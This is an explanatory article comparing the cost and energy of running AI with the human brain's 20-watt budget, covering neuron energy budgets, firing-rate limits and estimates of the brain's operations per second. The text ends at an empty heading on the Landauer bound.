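# Comparing the cost of running AI with the energy and signalling budget of the human brain

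## What is being compared when AI is priced against a brain?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Researchers have long used the brain as a yardstick to predict when human-level AI will become cheap. They estimate how much computing a brain does, work out what the same amount costs on a machine, and project the falling cost of computing to the year when the machine is as cheap as a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known of these forecasts. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the biology behind such estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

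The comparison mixes units from electricity, biology and computing, and it is easy to slip from one to another without noticing.

### Watts, joules and kilowatt-hours

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Energy is measured in joules, and one watt is one joule per second, so a brain running at about 20 watts uses about 20 joules every second. Electricity companies bill in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. *Measuring electricity*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration, gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours in five hours, an amount a brain would use in about ten hours.

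A brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours of energy in one hour. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost $0.002, or a fifth of a cent. Ten cents is close to what American industry pays. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives average prices for August 2026 of 9.64 cents for industrial customers and 18.16 cents for households. At the household price, the brain's hour would cost a little over a third of a cent. Brains get their energy from food, so these figures are only what the same energy would cost as electricity.

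### Spikes, synapses and floating-point operations

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and a human brain has somewhat under 100 billion of them. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike (also called an action potential), a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. The fibre branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies from synapse to synapse and changes with the past activity of both neurons, which is one of the ways brains learn.

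The human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, a range of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. The brain's signalling budget is the energy it uses to send and receive signals, as opposed to keeping its cells alive.

Machine computing is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a computer does per second. Artificial neural networks mostly multiply inputs by weights and add up the results, so most estimates of the brain's computing assume that a synaptic event is equivalent to one or a few FLOPs. A brain-equivalent is the amount of computing an author takes to match one human brain, whichever way the author counts it.

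Computers and brains can also be compared on measures other than FLOP/s. Computers have to move data between their parts, which on some jobs takes more resources than the arithmetic. *Brain performance in TEPS*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, therefore uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine follows links in a large graph. A brain is also a graph, with neurons as points and synapses as links.

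Dividing power by speed gives energy per operation. A machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts uses 10^-12 joules per FLOP. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses a fiftieth as much energy per FLOP. Dividing speed by price gives price-performance. The V100, a widely used AI chip that Carlsmith uses as an example, offered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, or 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.

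AI systems use computing for both training and inference. Training produces the model by running it repeatedly on examples or practice games and adjusting its weights. Inference is running the model once it has been trained. Training can take far more computation than a single use of the model. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Comparisons with the brain's 20 watts are nearly always about inference.

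### The argument in four steps

With the units in place, the argument itself is short.

1. Count what the brain does per second, in FLOP/s, TEPS or some other unit.
2. Find out what it costs, in dollars or in watts, to do the same count on a machine.
3. Divide the machine's figure by the human one. The result is the gap.
4. Work out how long the gap will take to close at the rate at which hardware is improving.

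Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, lists the inputs for a comparison in dollars: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone is likely to pay for it.

The last step is a division of logarithms, because hardware improves by a roughly constant factor each year and the factors multiply. If machines get R times better every year, they are R^T times better after T years, and the gap closes when R^T equals the gap. Hence

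T = log(gap) / log(yearly improvement factor)

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses the same formula, written as T = log_R(H/C). H is the computing per dollar needed for hardware to match a human at the same cost as a human, C is the computing per dollar on sale now, and R is one plus the yearly growth rate.

Suppose a brain-equivalent costs $100,000 an hour to run, a person costs $100 an hour, and the price of computing falls by a factor of ten every four years, or about 1.78 every year. The gap is a factor of 1,000. The base-ten logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1.78 is about 0.25, so T is 3 divided by 0.25, or 12 years. Counting in four-year steps gives the same result, because the hourly cost falls to $10,000 after four years, $1,000 after eight and $100 after twelve.

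Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, large errors in some inputs have a fairly small effect on the date. Undercounting the brain's operations by a factor of ten shifts it by only four years. Replacing the $100 person with one who costs $25 multiplies the gap by four and adds about two and a half years. The date is much more sensitive to the rate at which prices fall. If they fall tenfold every ten years instead of every four, the same 1,000-fold gap takes 30 years to close, and the tenfold undercount shifts the date by ten years. A gap smaller than one gives a negative T, which means the crossing has already happened.

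Converting a machine's price into an hourly rate also involves an unstated assumption about how many hours it runs. AI Impacts assumes that hardware lasts about three years, so a machine competing with a $100-an-hour human could cost about $2.6 million to buy. That figure counts $100 for every hour of the three years, including nights and weekends. At that price, a machine that worked only 40 hours a week would cost about $420 per hour of use.

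### Energy parity, cost parity and the cost of a task

Step two of the argument can use either dollars or watts, and the target depends on which is used. Energy parity is reached when a machine performs a brain-equivalent on no more power than a brain uses. Cost parity is reached when running an AI that does a person's work costs no more per hour than the person. Progress towards energy parity depends on operations per joule, while progress towards cost parity depends on operations per dollar, and the two may not improve at the same rate.

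Researchers choose different figures for the cost of human work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a threshold of $25 an hour for a machine doing the work of one human. They require AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so a superhuman but expensive system would not qualify. Grace uses $50 in one place and $100 in another, and AI Impacts uses about $100.

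At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the brain's energy would cost a fifth of a cent an hour. A person paid $25 an hour costs 12,500 times as much, and one paid $100 costs 50,000 times as much. At the same electricity rate, a machine could draw 250 kilowatts, the power of 12,500 brains, before its electricity alone cost $25 an hour. A phrase like "as cheap as a brain" is therefore ambiguous. AI Impacts defines human-level hardware as matching the brain's computing at no greater cost than that of running a human brain. That could easily suggest the energy bill, but the $100 in its calculation is what a person earns.

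A machine can reach energy parity with the brain without reaching cost parity with a human worker, or the reverse. Suppose a machine performs a brain-equivalent of computation on 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power needed for energy parity. If its electricity costs $2 an hour and its chips and everything else cost another $10, it is still much cheaper than a worker who costs $25 an hour, provided it can do the worker's job. Another machine might reach energy parity by using only 20 watts, but if its chips cost $200 for every hour of their working life, almost nobody would use it.

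Both measures are rates, per second or per hour, but employers mostly want finished work. The cost of a finished task depends on how long the machine takes, how often it succeeds and how much human checking the result needs. An AI at $30 an hour costs more per hour than a person at $25, but if it does in six minutes what takes the person an hour, the task costs $3 instead of $25. If only one attempt in five succeeds, the average cost rises to $15. If someone at $25 an hour must then spend half an hour picking out the good attempt, the total is $27.50, which is more than the person would have cost.

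A machine can draw more power than a brain and still use less energy on a task. A person's brain, at 20 watts, uses 20 watt-hours in an hour of work. A machine that draws 1,000 watts and finishes the same task in one minute uses about 17 watt-hours, although its power is fifty times the brain's and it may use far more energy per operation. Energy per operation, energy per finished task and money per finished task are three different quantities, and a machine can do better than a brain on any one of them and worse on the other two.

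### What the argument takes for granted

Counting the brain's activity requires deciding what to count. Spikes and synapses are the obvious candidates, but neurons also release chemicals that spread to many nearby cells, some pass electrical signals directly through channels between them, and the non-neuronal cells known as glia may also contribute. Carlsmith found that experts disagreed about the burden of proof, with some wanting evidence that a simple model needs more detail and others wanting evidence that any detail can be left out. The question is unresolved even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith was writing, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

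A unit used to measure the brain must also apply to a machine. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. No particular number of bricks corresponds to the steel bridge itself. One can ask how many would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic, but the minimum might be far lower than any estimate based on the steel bridge. The choice of unit can also change the price enormously. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, which uses 2015 prices, puts a brain-equivalent at no more than seven cents an hour when measured by stored data and at least $4,700 an hour when measured in TEPS (traversed edges per second). A machine also needs enough of every resource at the same time. Carlsmith recounts that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed for its synaptic weights and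 had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

The fourth step assumes that a past trend will continue, which it may not. Grace used a tenfold fall in price every four years. By 2017 AI Impacts thought that the recent pace was tenfold every 10 to 16 years, although the longer record still fitted a tenfold fall every four years. At the slower pace, the 12-year wait in the hypothetical example above becomes 30 to 48 years.

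Brain-equivalent hardware can do a person's work only if its software uses it as efficiently as the brain uses its own hardware, which is how AI Impacts defines human-level software. Better software would need less hardware, and worse software would need more. Grace describes two extremes. The brain may rely on easy ideas that anyone with enough hardware would soon find, or on undiscovered algorithms that no affordable amount of hardware could make up for. Grace thinks the truth probably lies in between, so human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive when brain-equivalent hardware does, though the hardware's arrival doesn't predict it. The weight that date deserves depends almost entirely on this assumption about software.

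The argument also considers only the cost of running a system. The hourly price of inference excludes the cost of training unless the owner adds a share of it to every hour sold. That share is smaller when the model is widely used, because millions of copies can split the training cost. The human side of the comparison has a similar omission. Counting 20 watts for an hour of an accountant's time leaves out the roughly two decades it took to raise and educate the accountant.

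## What does the brain spend its 20 watts on?

### Where the figure comes from

The brain burns glucose with oxygen, so we can calculate its power from how much of either it takes from the blood. BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* quotes the physiologist Louis Sokoloff's figure of 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute, which is 49 millilitres a minute for a 1,400-gram brain. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 17 watts. Glucose measurements give a slightly higher figure. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a median glucose consumption of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. Each milligram releases about 15.6 joules, which gives 20 watts.

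The brain's 20 watts are a fifth of the body's energy use, though the brain makes up only 2% of body weight. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) puts the brain's share of energy use in infants at close to half.

Thinking hard barely changes the brain's total energy use. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's background activity, reports that a task often adds less than 5%. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) gives reductions of 10 to 30% for sleep and 50% for coma.

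### How a neuron spends energy

Cells first convert glucose into ATP, a small molecule that powers most of their machinery. Lennie assumes 30 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose. Most of the ATP used for signalling drives ion pumps in the neuron's membrane. These keep sodium scarce and potassium plentiful inside the cell, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. A pump pushes out three sodium ions for each ATP molecule it uses. Ions leak through the membrane, so the pumps have to keep running to maintain the resting potential, which is the voltage when the neuron is silent.

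During a spike, channels in the neuron's membrane open, sodium rushes in and potassium flows out. The stored voltage powers the spike, and the neuron uses energy afterwards to pump the ions back.

Signalling across each synapse takes more energy. The arriving spike lets in calcium, which makes a vesicle, a tiny packet of transmitter, release its contents into the gap. The transmitter, which is glutamate in most of the cortex, opens channels on the receiving neuron. Sodium flows in, and that neuron's pumps have to remove it. The sending neuron rebuilds its vesicle, while neighbouring glia take up the used glutamate and prepare it for reuse. In Lennie's figures, releasing and recycling one vesicle takes about 23,000 ATP molecules, and restoring the receiving neuron's ion balance takes about 137,000, or about six times as many.

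### The rodent budgets

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up these costs for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They used measurements of neurons' size, shape and electrical behaviour to calculate how many ions cross the membrane in each process, then converted those counts into ATP use. They assumed that an average neuron fires four times a second.

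BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* lists the energy use of one spike as 3.84 × 10^8 ATP molecules for the pulse itself and 3.28 × 10^8 for the glutamate signalling it triggers. A neuron uses 3.29 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second in total, including those used to maintain its resting potential.

The figure for the pulse turned out to be much too high. Attwell and Laughlin had calculated the least sodium that could produce the voltage change and multiplied it by four, a factor taken from the giant axon of the squid. Some multiplier is necessary because potassium leaving the cell offsets sodium entering at the same time, so extra sodium has to come in. Later recordings from mammals showed much less overlap between the two flows, and in the main neurons of the cortex the factor is 1.24.

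*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) repeated the calculation with the new factor. This lowered the estimated energy used by spikes by 69% and that used by all signalling in the cortex by about a third, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute.

| Share of signalling energy, rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
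|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

The receptors use about 10 micromoles in both budgets, so their share rose only because the total shrank. The figure in the last row may still be too low. A more recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, cites experiments in which blocking ATP production sharply reduced the ability of nerve endings to retrieve their vesicles.

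These percentages don't apply to the whole brain. In the cortex of the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, Howarth and colleagues estimate that 54% of signalling energy goes to maintaining resting potentials and only 17% to spikes. Most of it goes to tiny granule cells, which must each keep a long, thin fibre charged whether or not they fire.

Both budgets also leave out upkeep, such as rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton and its membranes. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work that puts upkeep at a quarter of signalling, or a fifth of the total. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly on processing information. They blocked one upkeep process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the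 change in oxygen use. Turnover of the cell skeleton and making fats used a lot of energy, while making proteins used little. If this range holds for people, the signalling budget of a 20-watt brain is between 10 and 16 watts.

Howarth and colleagues could check their total against measured energy use in rat cortex, which is 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. If upkeep is a quarter of the total, the total comes to 27.2, which is too low, but if upkeep is half, it comes to 40.7, which is within the range. This is a loose check, because upkeep is the least certain entry in the budget and adjusting it can offset almost any error in the others.

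### How the budget limits firing

Lennie adapted the 2001 budget to the human cortex to estimate how much firing the brain's energy supply can support. Human cortical neurons have fibres about 2.5 times as long as those of rodents, and Lennie assumes that each neuron has 17,500 synapses, half of which fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. By this estimate, one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Restoring ions in the receiving neurons accounts for 52% of this, the spike itself for 39%, and transmitter release and recycling for 9%.

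The other half of the calculation starts from measured glucose use. The human cortex gets through about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute, which is 44% of the brain's total. Drugs that block the ion pumps cut consumption by about half, so the pumps take 1.7 × 10^21. Resting potentials in neurons and glia need 1.3 × 10^21 of that, leaving 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes, or 6.5 × 10^18 a second. The cortex has 19 billion neurons, and each spike costs the pumps 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules, so

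average rate = 6.5 × 10^18 / (1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

The energy supply of the human cortex limits its neurons to an average of about one spike every six seconds. If the average rose to 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 spikes a second, it would use more than the whole body normally does.

Neurons in monkeys doing a task can briefly fire up to 100 times a second, but the brain's energy budget allows only a few to fire this fast at once. Lennie counts ten spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. The budget supports a strong signal in one neuron out of 312, provided all the others are silent. Some regions can exceed this for a while at the expense of the rest. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene,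 enough for between one neuron in 63 and one in 25 to fire strongly. But if even 3% of the neurons in every active region fired this strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once.

The figure of 0.16 spikes a second seems sensitive to individual inputs, although Lennie varied them and concluded that no single one matters much. The energy available for spikes is what remains after subtracting larger uses, so a modest error in one of those becomes a proportionally large error in the remainder. Published values for the pumps' share of energy run from 40% to 60%, and by Lennie's account the energy budget can support 0.02 spikes a second at 40% and 0.30 at 60%. Changing several inputs at once in the direction of less energy per spike gives 0.94.

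Lennie also used the squid factor. Reducing the estimated energy of the pulse by 69%, as Howarth and colleagues did for rats, raises the sustainable firing rate only to about 0.22, because synapses account for most of the energy a human spike uses. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but activity must still be sparse under every one of these changes.

Scaling from rats to people adds a further uncertainty. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. This can be consistent with Lennie's estimate that a spike takes three times as much energy in a human neuron as in a rat's, but only if human neurons fire less often. The four spikes a second used in the rodent budgets would then be a poor guide to firing rates in the human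 brain.

### Energy per spike and per synaptic event

Comparisons with computers usually reduce the brain's energy use to two numbers, the energy of a spike and that of a synaptic event. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports the physicist Karlheinz Meier's estimate of 10^-10 joules per spike and 10^-14 joules per synaptic event. Markovic and colleagues give 60 picojoules (6 × 10^-11 joules) per spike and 26 femtojoules (2.6 × 10^-14 joules) per synaptic event. Meier's estimate is higher than theirs for a spike and lower for a synaptic event.

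Meier's figures are round numbers that fit the total. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second at 10^-10 joules per spike, they use 10 watts. If 10^15 synapses each receive one spike a second at 10^-14 joules per transmission, they use another 10. That adds up to exactly 20 watts, leaving nothing for resting potentials or upkeep. Sandberg also gives a version calculated from ATP, but it too uses powers of ten: 10^9 molecules per spike, 10^5 per transmission and 10^-19 joules per molecule.

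In *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*, Markovic and colleagues base their figures on 3.8 × 10^8 ATP molecules per spike and 1.6 × 10^5 per synaptic event. The first number is Attwell and Laughlin's estimate for a rodent spike, including the correction based on squid axons. The second matches Lennie's figures for one vesicle, counting both sides of the synapse. Markovic and colleagues convert ATP to joules at about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules per molecule. At that rate, 30 ATP molecules account for roughly all the energy in a glucose molecule, so their joule figures include the heat lost in making ATP and can be compared directly with the brain's 20 watts.

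Another source of confusion is that "energy per spike" can mean the pulse alone or the pulse plus everything it causes at synapses. Converting every ATP count at the same 1.6 × 10^-19 joules shows how much this matters:

| Estimate | What it covers | ATP molecules | Picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat, pulse alone | 1.2 × 10^8 | 19 |
| Attwell and Laughlin | Rodent, pulse alone | 3.8 × 10^8 | 61 |
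| Attwell and Laughlin | Rodent, pulse and synapses | 7.1 × 10^8 | 114 |
| Lennie | Human, pulse and synapses | 2.4 × 10^9 | 384 |

The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, and the two describe different things.

### Multiplying up to 20 watts

The energy of a synaptic event gives a simple check on the whole budget. Suppose the brain has 10^15 synapses, each receives one spike a second, and each event costs 26 femtojoules:

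10^15 × 1 × 2.6 × 10^-14 joules = 26 watts

That is more than the whole brain uses, even without counting spikes, resting potentials or upkeep. With 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range, the calculation gives 2.6 watts.

However, a synapse uses 26 femtojoules only when it releases a vesicle, and most arriving spikes don't trigger a release. Markovic and colleagues give a typical release probability of 25%. If failed releases use almost no energy, the average per synaptic event is about 6.5 femtojoules, and the two totals fall to 6.5 and 0.65 watts, both within the budget.

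The firing rate is just as uncertain as the synapse count. Lennie's best estimate is 0.16 spikes a second, Meier used 1, and other figures for the human brain run from about 0.1 to 2. Over that range, with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, synaptic events use from 0.07 to 13 watts. The calculation can rule out the combinations that use the most power, but it can't determine which of the others is right.

The energy per synaptic operation can also be estimated from the brain's total power. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses 20 watts, 0.7 spikes a second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and finds that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. That is 29 to 290 femtojoules each, between four and 44 times the 6.5 femtojoules above. This estimate attributes all of the brain's energy use to its synapses, including resting potentials and upkeep, while the 6.5 femtojoules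 covers only what happens when a spike arrives.

Measurements of cortical tissue give some reason to doubt the higher synapse count. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of primate cortex by its density of synapses to get 1.6 to 2.8 × 10^5 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At the conversion rate above, 10^15 such synapses would need 26 to 45 watts, which is more than the whole brain's 20. Either the brain has fewer than 10^15 synapses or many of the synapses outside the cortex use much less energy. Lennie's density and volume imply about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the human cortex.

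### Separating communication from computation

Attwell and Laughlin, Lennie, and Howarth and colleagues divide energy use by biological process, whereas Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide it by purpose. They class the way a neuron combines its inputs as computation, and spikes and transmitter release as communication. They estimate that computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication about 3.5. Both figures count only energy delivered as ATP in the cortex, so they are not shares of the 20 watts of glucose that the whole brain burns.

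*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites Levy and Calvert for the statement that about 95% of neural energy goes to communication, and uses it in choosing a figure for the brain's operations per second. But the 35-to-1 ratio compares only communication and computation in the cortex, and leaves out much of the energy the brain uses. The 3.5 watts for communication is less than a fifth of the brain's 20 watts.

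The ratio between computation and communication also depends heavily on how energy uses are classified. In the budget by Howarth and colleagues, half of the signalling energy goes on currents through the receiving neuron's receptors. If those currents count as computation, and spikes and transmitter release count as communication, computation uses 50% of the signalling energy and communication 30%. The rodent budgets cover only grey matter, so including long-distance fibres shifts the balance towards communication, but much of the disagreement is about definitions.

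The brain's energy use is hard to divide between computation and communication. In a synapse, the same flow of ions transmits a signal and multiplies it by a weight. A spike carries a result to other neurons, but whether the neuron fires is also part of the computation. Maintaining the resting potential keeps a neuron ready both to combine inputs and to send signals, and there is no obvious rule for dividing the energy this takes between the two.

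A conventional chip has separate circuits for arithmetic and memory, with wires between them, so engineers can measure the energy of each. A comparison with the brain has to include the same functions on both sides. Comparing the energy of a chip's arithmetic alone with the brain's full 20 watts makes the chip look too efficient, because it leaves out the energy used to move data. The opposite error is to compare a whole computer with Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts, which makes the brain look 200 times as efficient as the 20-watt figure does.

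## How many operations per second does a brain perform?

Physiologists' estimates of the brain's power use agree to within a few watts, but its operations per second are harder to estimate. Neurons don't perform floating-point arithmetic, so estimating the brain's FLOP/s means choosing which biological events to count and how many operations each one counts as.

Estimates vary enormously with the level of detail being simulated. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate the 20-watt human brain. Carlsmith reports their figures as 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons, 10^18 for a model of individual neurons and their spikes, 10^25 for one that includes the cells' chemistry, and 10^43 for one that follows single molecules.

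Carlsmith asks the narrower question of how much computing would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper or solving a difficult software problem. Carlsmith discusses four methods of answering it. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing required to the whole brain. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells and synapses. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a maximum. The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, uses the amount of information the brain moves.

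### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec used the functional method. The retina is a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye, with about 100 million light-sensitive cells and about a million output fibres running to the brain. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Multiplying by 100,000 to go from the retina to the whole brain gives

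10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 calculations per second, or 100 million MIPS

Both the estimate for the retina and the multiplier used to scale it up to the whole brain are doubtful. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion, according to Carlsmith (2020) in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter companion to the main study. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different lighting. The multiplier ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares the retina and the brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's retina estimate could imply anything from 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

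Newer models of the retina give much higher figures. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain, and these networks outperform simpler models on natural images. Carlsmith estimates that running such a network for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The same multipliers give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers because they depend on the size of the image and on how the models would scale to a million output cells. The networks may also use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

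Estimates based on other parts of the brain differ. Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum that took about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. Scaled to the brain's 10^11 neurons, that is 10^15 calculations per second. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. If labelling pictures were all the visual cortex did, scaling up from its roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons would give only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the classifier distinguishes only 1,000 categories and makes mistakes that people don't.

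The functional method works best where scientists know what the tissue does, and they don't know this for most of the brain. The retina is also an unusual sample, because it is more specialised and less able to learn than the rest of the brain.

### Merkle's estimate from energy

In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried to get an operation count from the brain's power. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with regular gaps, known as nodes of Ranvier, and a spike jumps from one gap to the next. As Sandberg recounts the calculation, Merkle assumed that the brain has 10 watts of usable power and that each jump takes 5 × 10^-15 joules:

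10 / (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

Merkle thought the number of operations a brain performs per second was about equal to its number of synaptic operations per second. Counting synapses directly gave 10^16 operations per second, and scaling up from the retina gave 10^12 to 10^14. Merkle's overall range was 10^13 to 10^16.

The energy calculation assigns all 10 watts to spikes travelling along fibres. In the rat budget by Howarth and colleagues, spikes use only about a fifth of the signalling energy in the cortex. If the same share held here, the count would fall to about 4 × 10^14. That would still be a count of signals, and converting it to FLOPs would require an assumption about how many FLOPs each signal is worth.

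### Counting synaptic events

The most common approach is to multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the number of operations per synaptic event. Kurzweil, Merkle and Bostrom all did this, as did the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and the physicist Max Tegmark. Carlsmith collected their inputs:

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|
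| Merkle (1989) | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 synaptic operations |
| Freitas (1996) | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits, or about 10^12 FLOPs |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | about 10^17 operations |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOPs |

Bostrom counted five bits for each signal, while Freitas treated 64 bits as one FLOP. Otherwise the estimates differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. They all rely on the same method, so they are not independent evidence for it.

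Lennie's energy budget for the cortex rules out average firing rates of 100 or 200 spikes a second per neuron, since even 13 would take more energy than the whole body normally uses. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's estimate would fall to 10^14 operations per second and Bostrom's to about 2.5 × 10^15.

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. A spike is all or nothing, so in the simplest case it adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition, or one FLOP. Estimates of how finely a synapse can set its strength range from less than one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

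The current through a synapse rises and falls over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that reproducing this takes 40 FLOPs per synaptic event, and that learning takes at least ten more. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for signalling, which raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Learning could require a similar amount of computation. The standard method of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, and several experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a figure in that range for the brain. Others were open to much higher numbers. Researchers have no agreed model of how the brain learns, so this is one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

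Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals would add much to the total. Some are rare. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, chemicals that spread to many cells at once. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. The argument is weaker for electrical synapses, the direct channels between cells. They are thought to be much rarer than chemical synapses, but they pass current continuously, so a simulation might have to update them a thousand times a second.

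The same issue affects the whole count, because counting operations only when a spike arrives assumes that simulating a synapse takes no computation between spikes. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, because nearly all its updates would be to synapses that no spike was reaching.

### Simulating every neuron

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires, which takes roughly as much computation as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron 1,000 times a second or more, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike a second.

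The cost per neuron depends on the model. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic of neuroscience, describe how the channels in a neuron's membrane open and close and how the resulting currents change its voltage. Eugene Izhikevich calculated in 2004 that they take about 1,200 FLOPs to simulate one millisecond of one neuron. Izhikevich's own model uses two much simpler equations and takes 13. For 10^11 neurons,

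Hodgkin-Huxley: 1,200 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Izhikevich: 13 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Izhikevich argues that the simpler model can reproduce the firing patterns of the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model. If so, nearly all the extra arithmetic in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations models how a neuron fires rather than when. An even simpler unit of the kind used in artificial networks, updated every ten milliseconds, would reduce the total to 10^13 operations per second.

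Experiments give simple models some support. One review found that these models could predict 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main neurons of the cortex. But in those experiments, researchers injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites, the branching fibres where a neuron receives most of its input. A full test isn't possible yet because nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain.

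Carlsmith's best guess is that Hodgkin-Huxley models of every neuron would be more than enough, and he suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view would agree. That again puts the top of the range at about 10^17 FLOP/s.

### The Landauer bound

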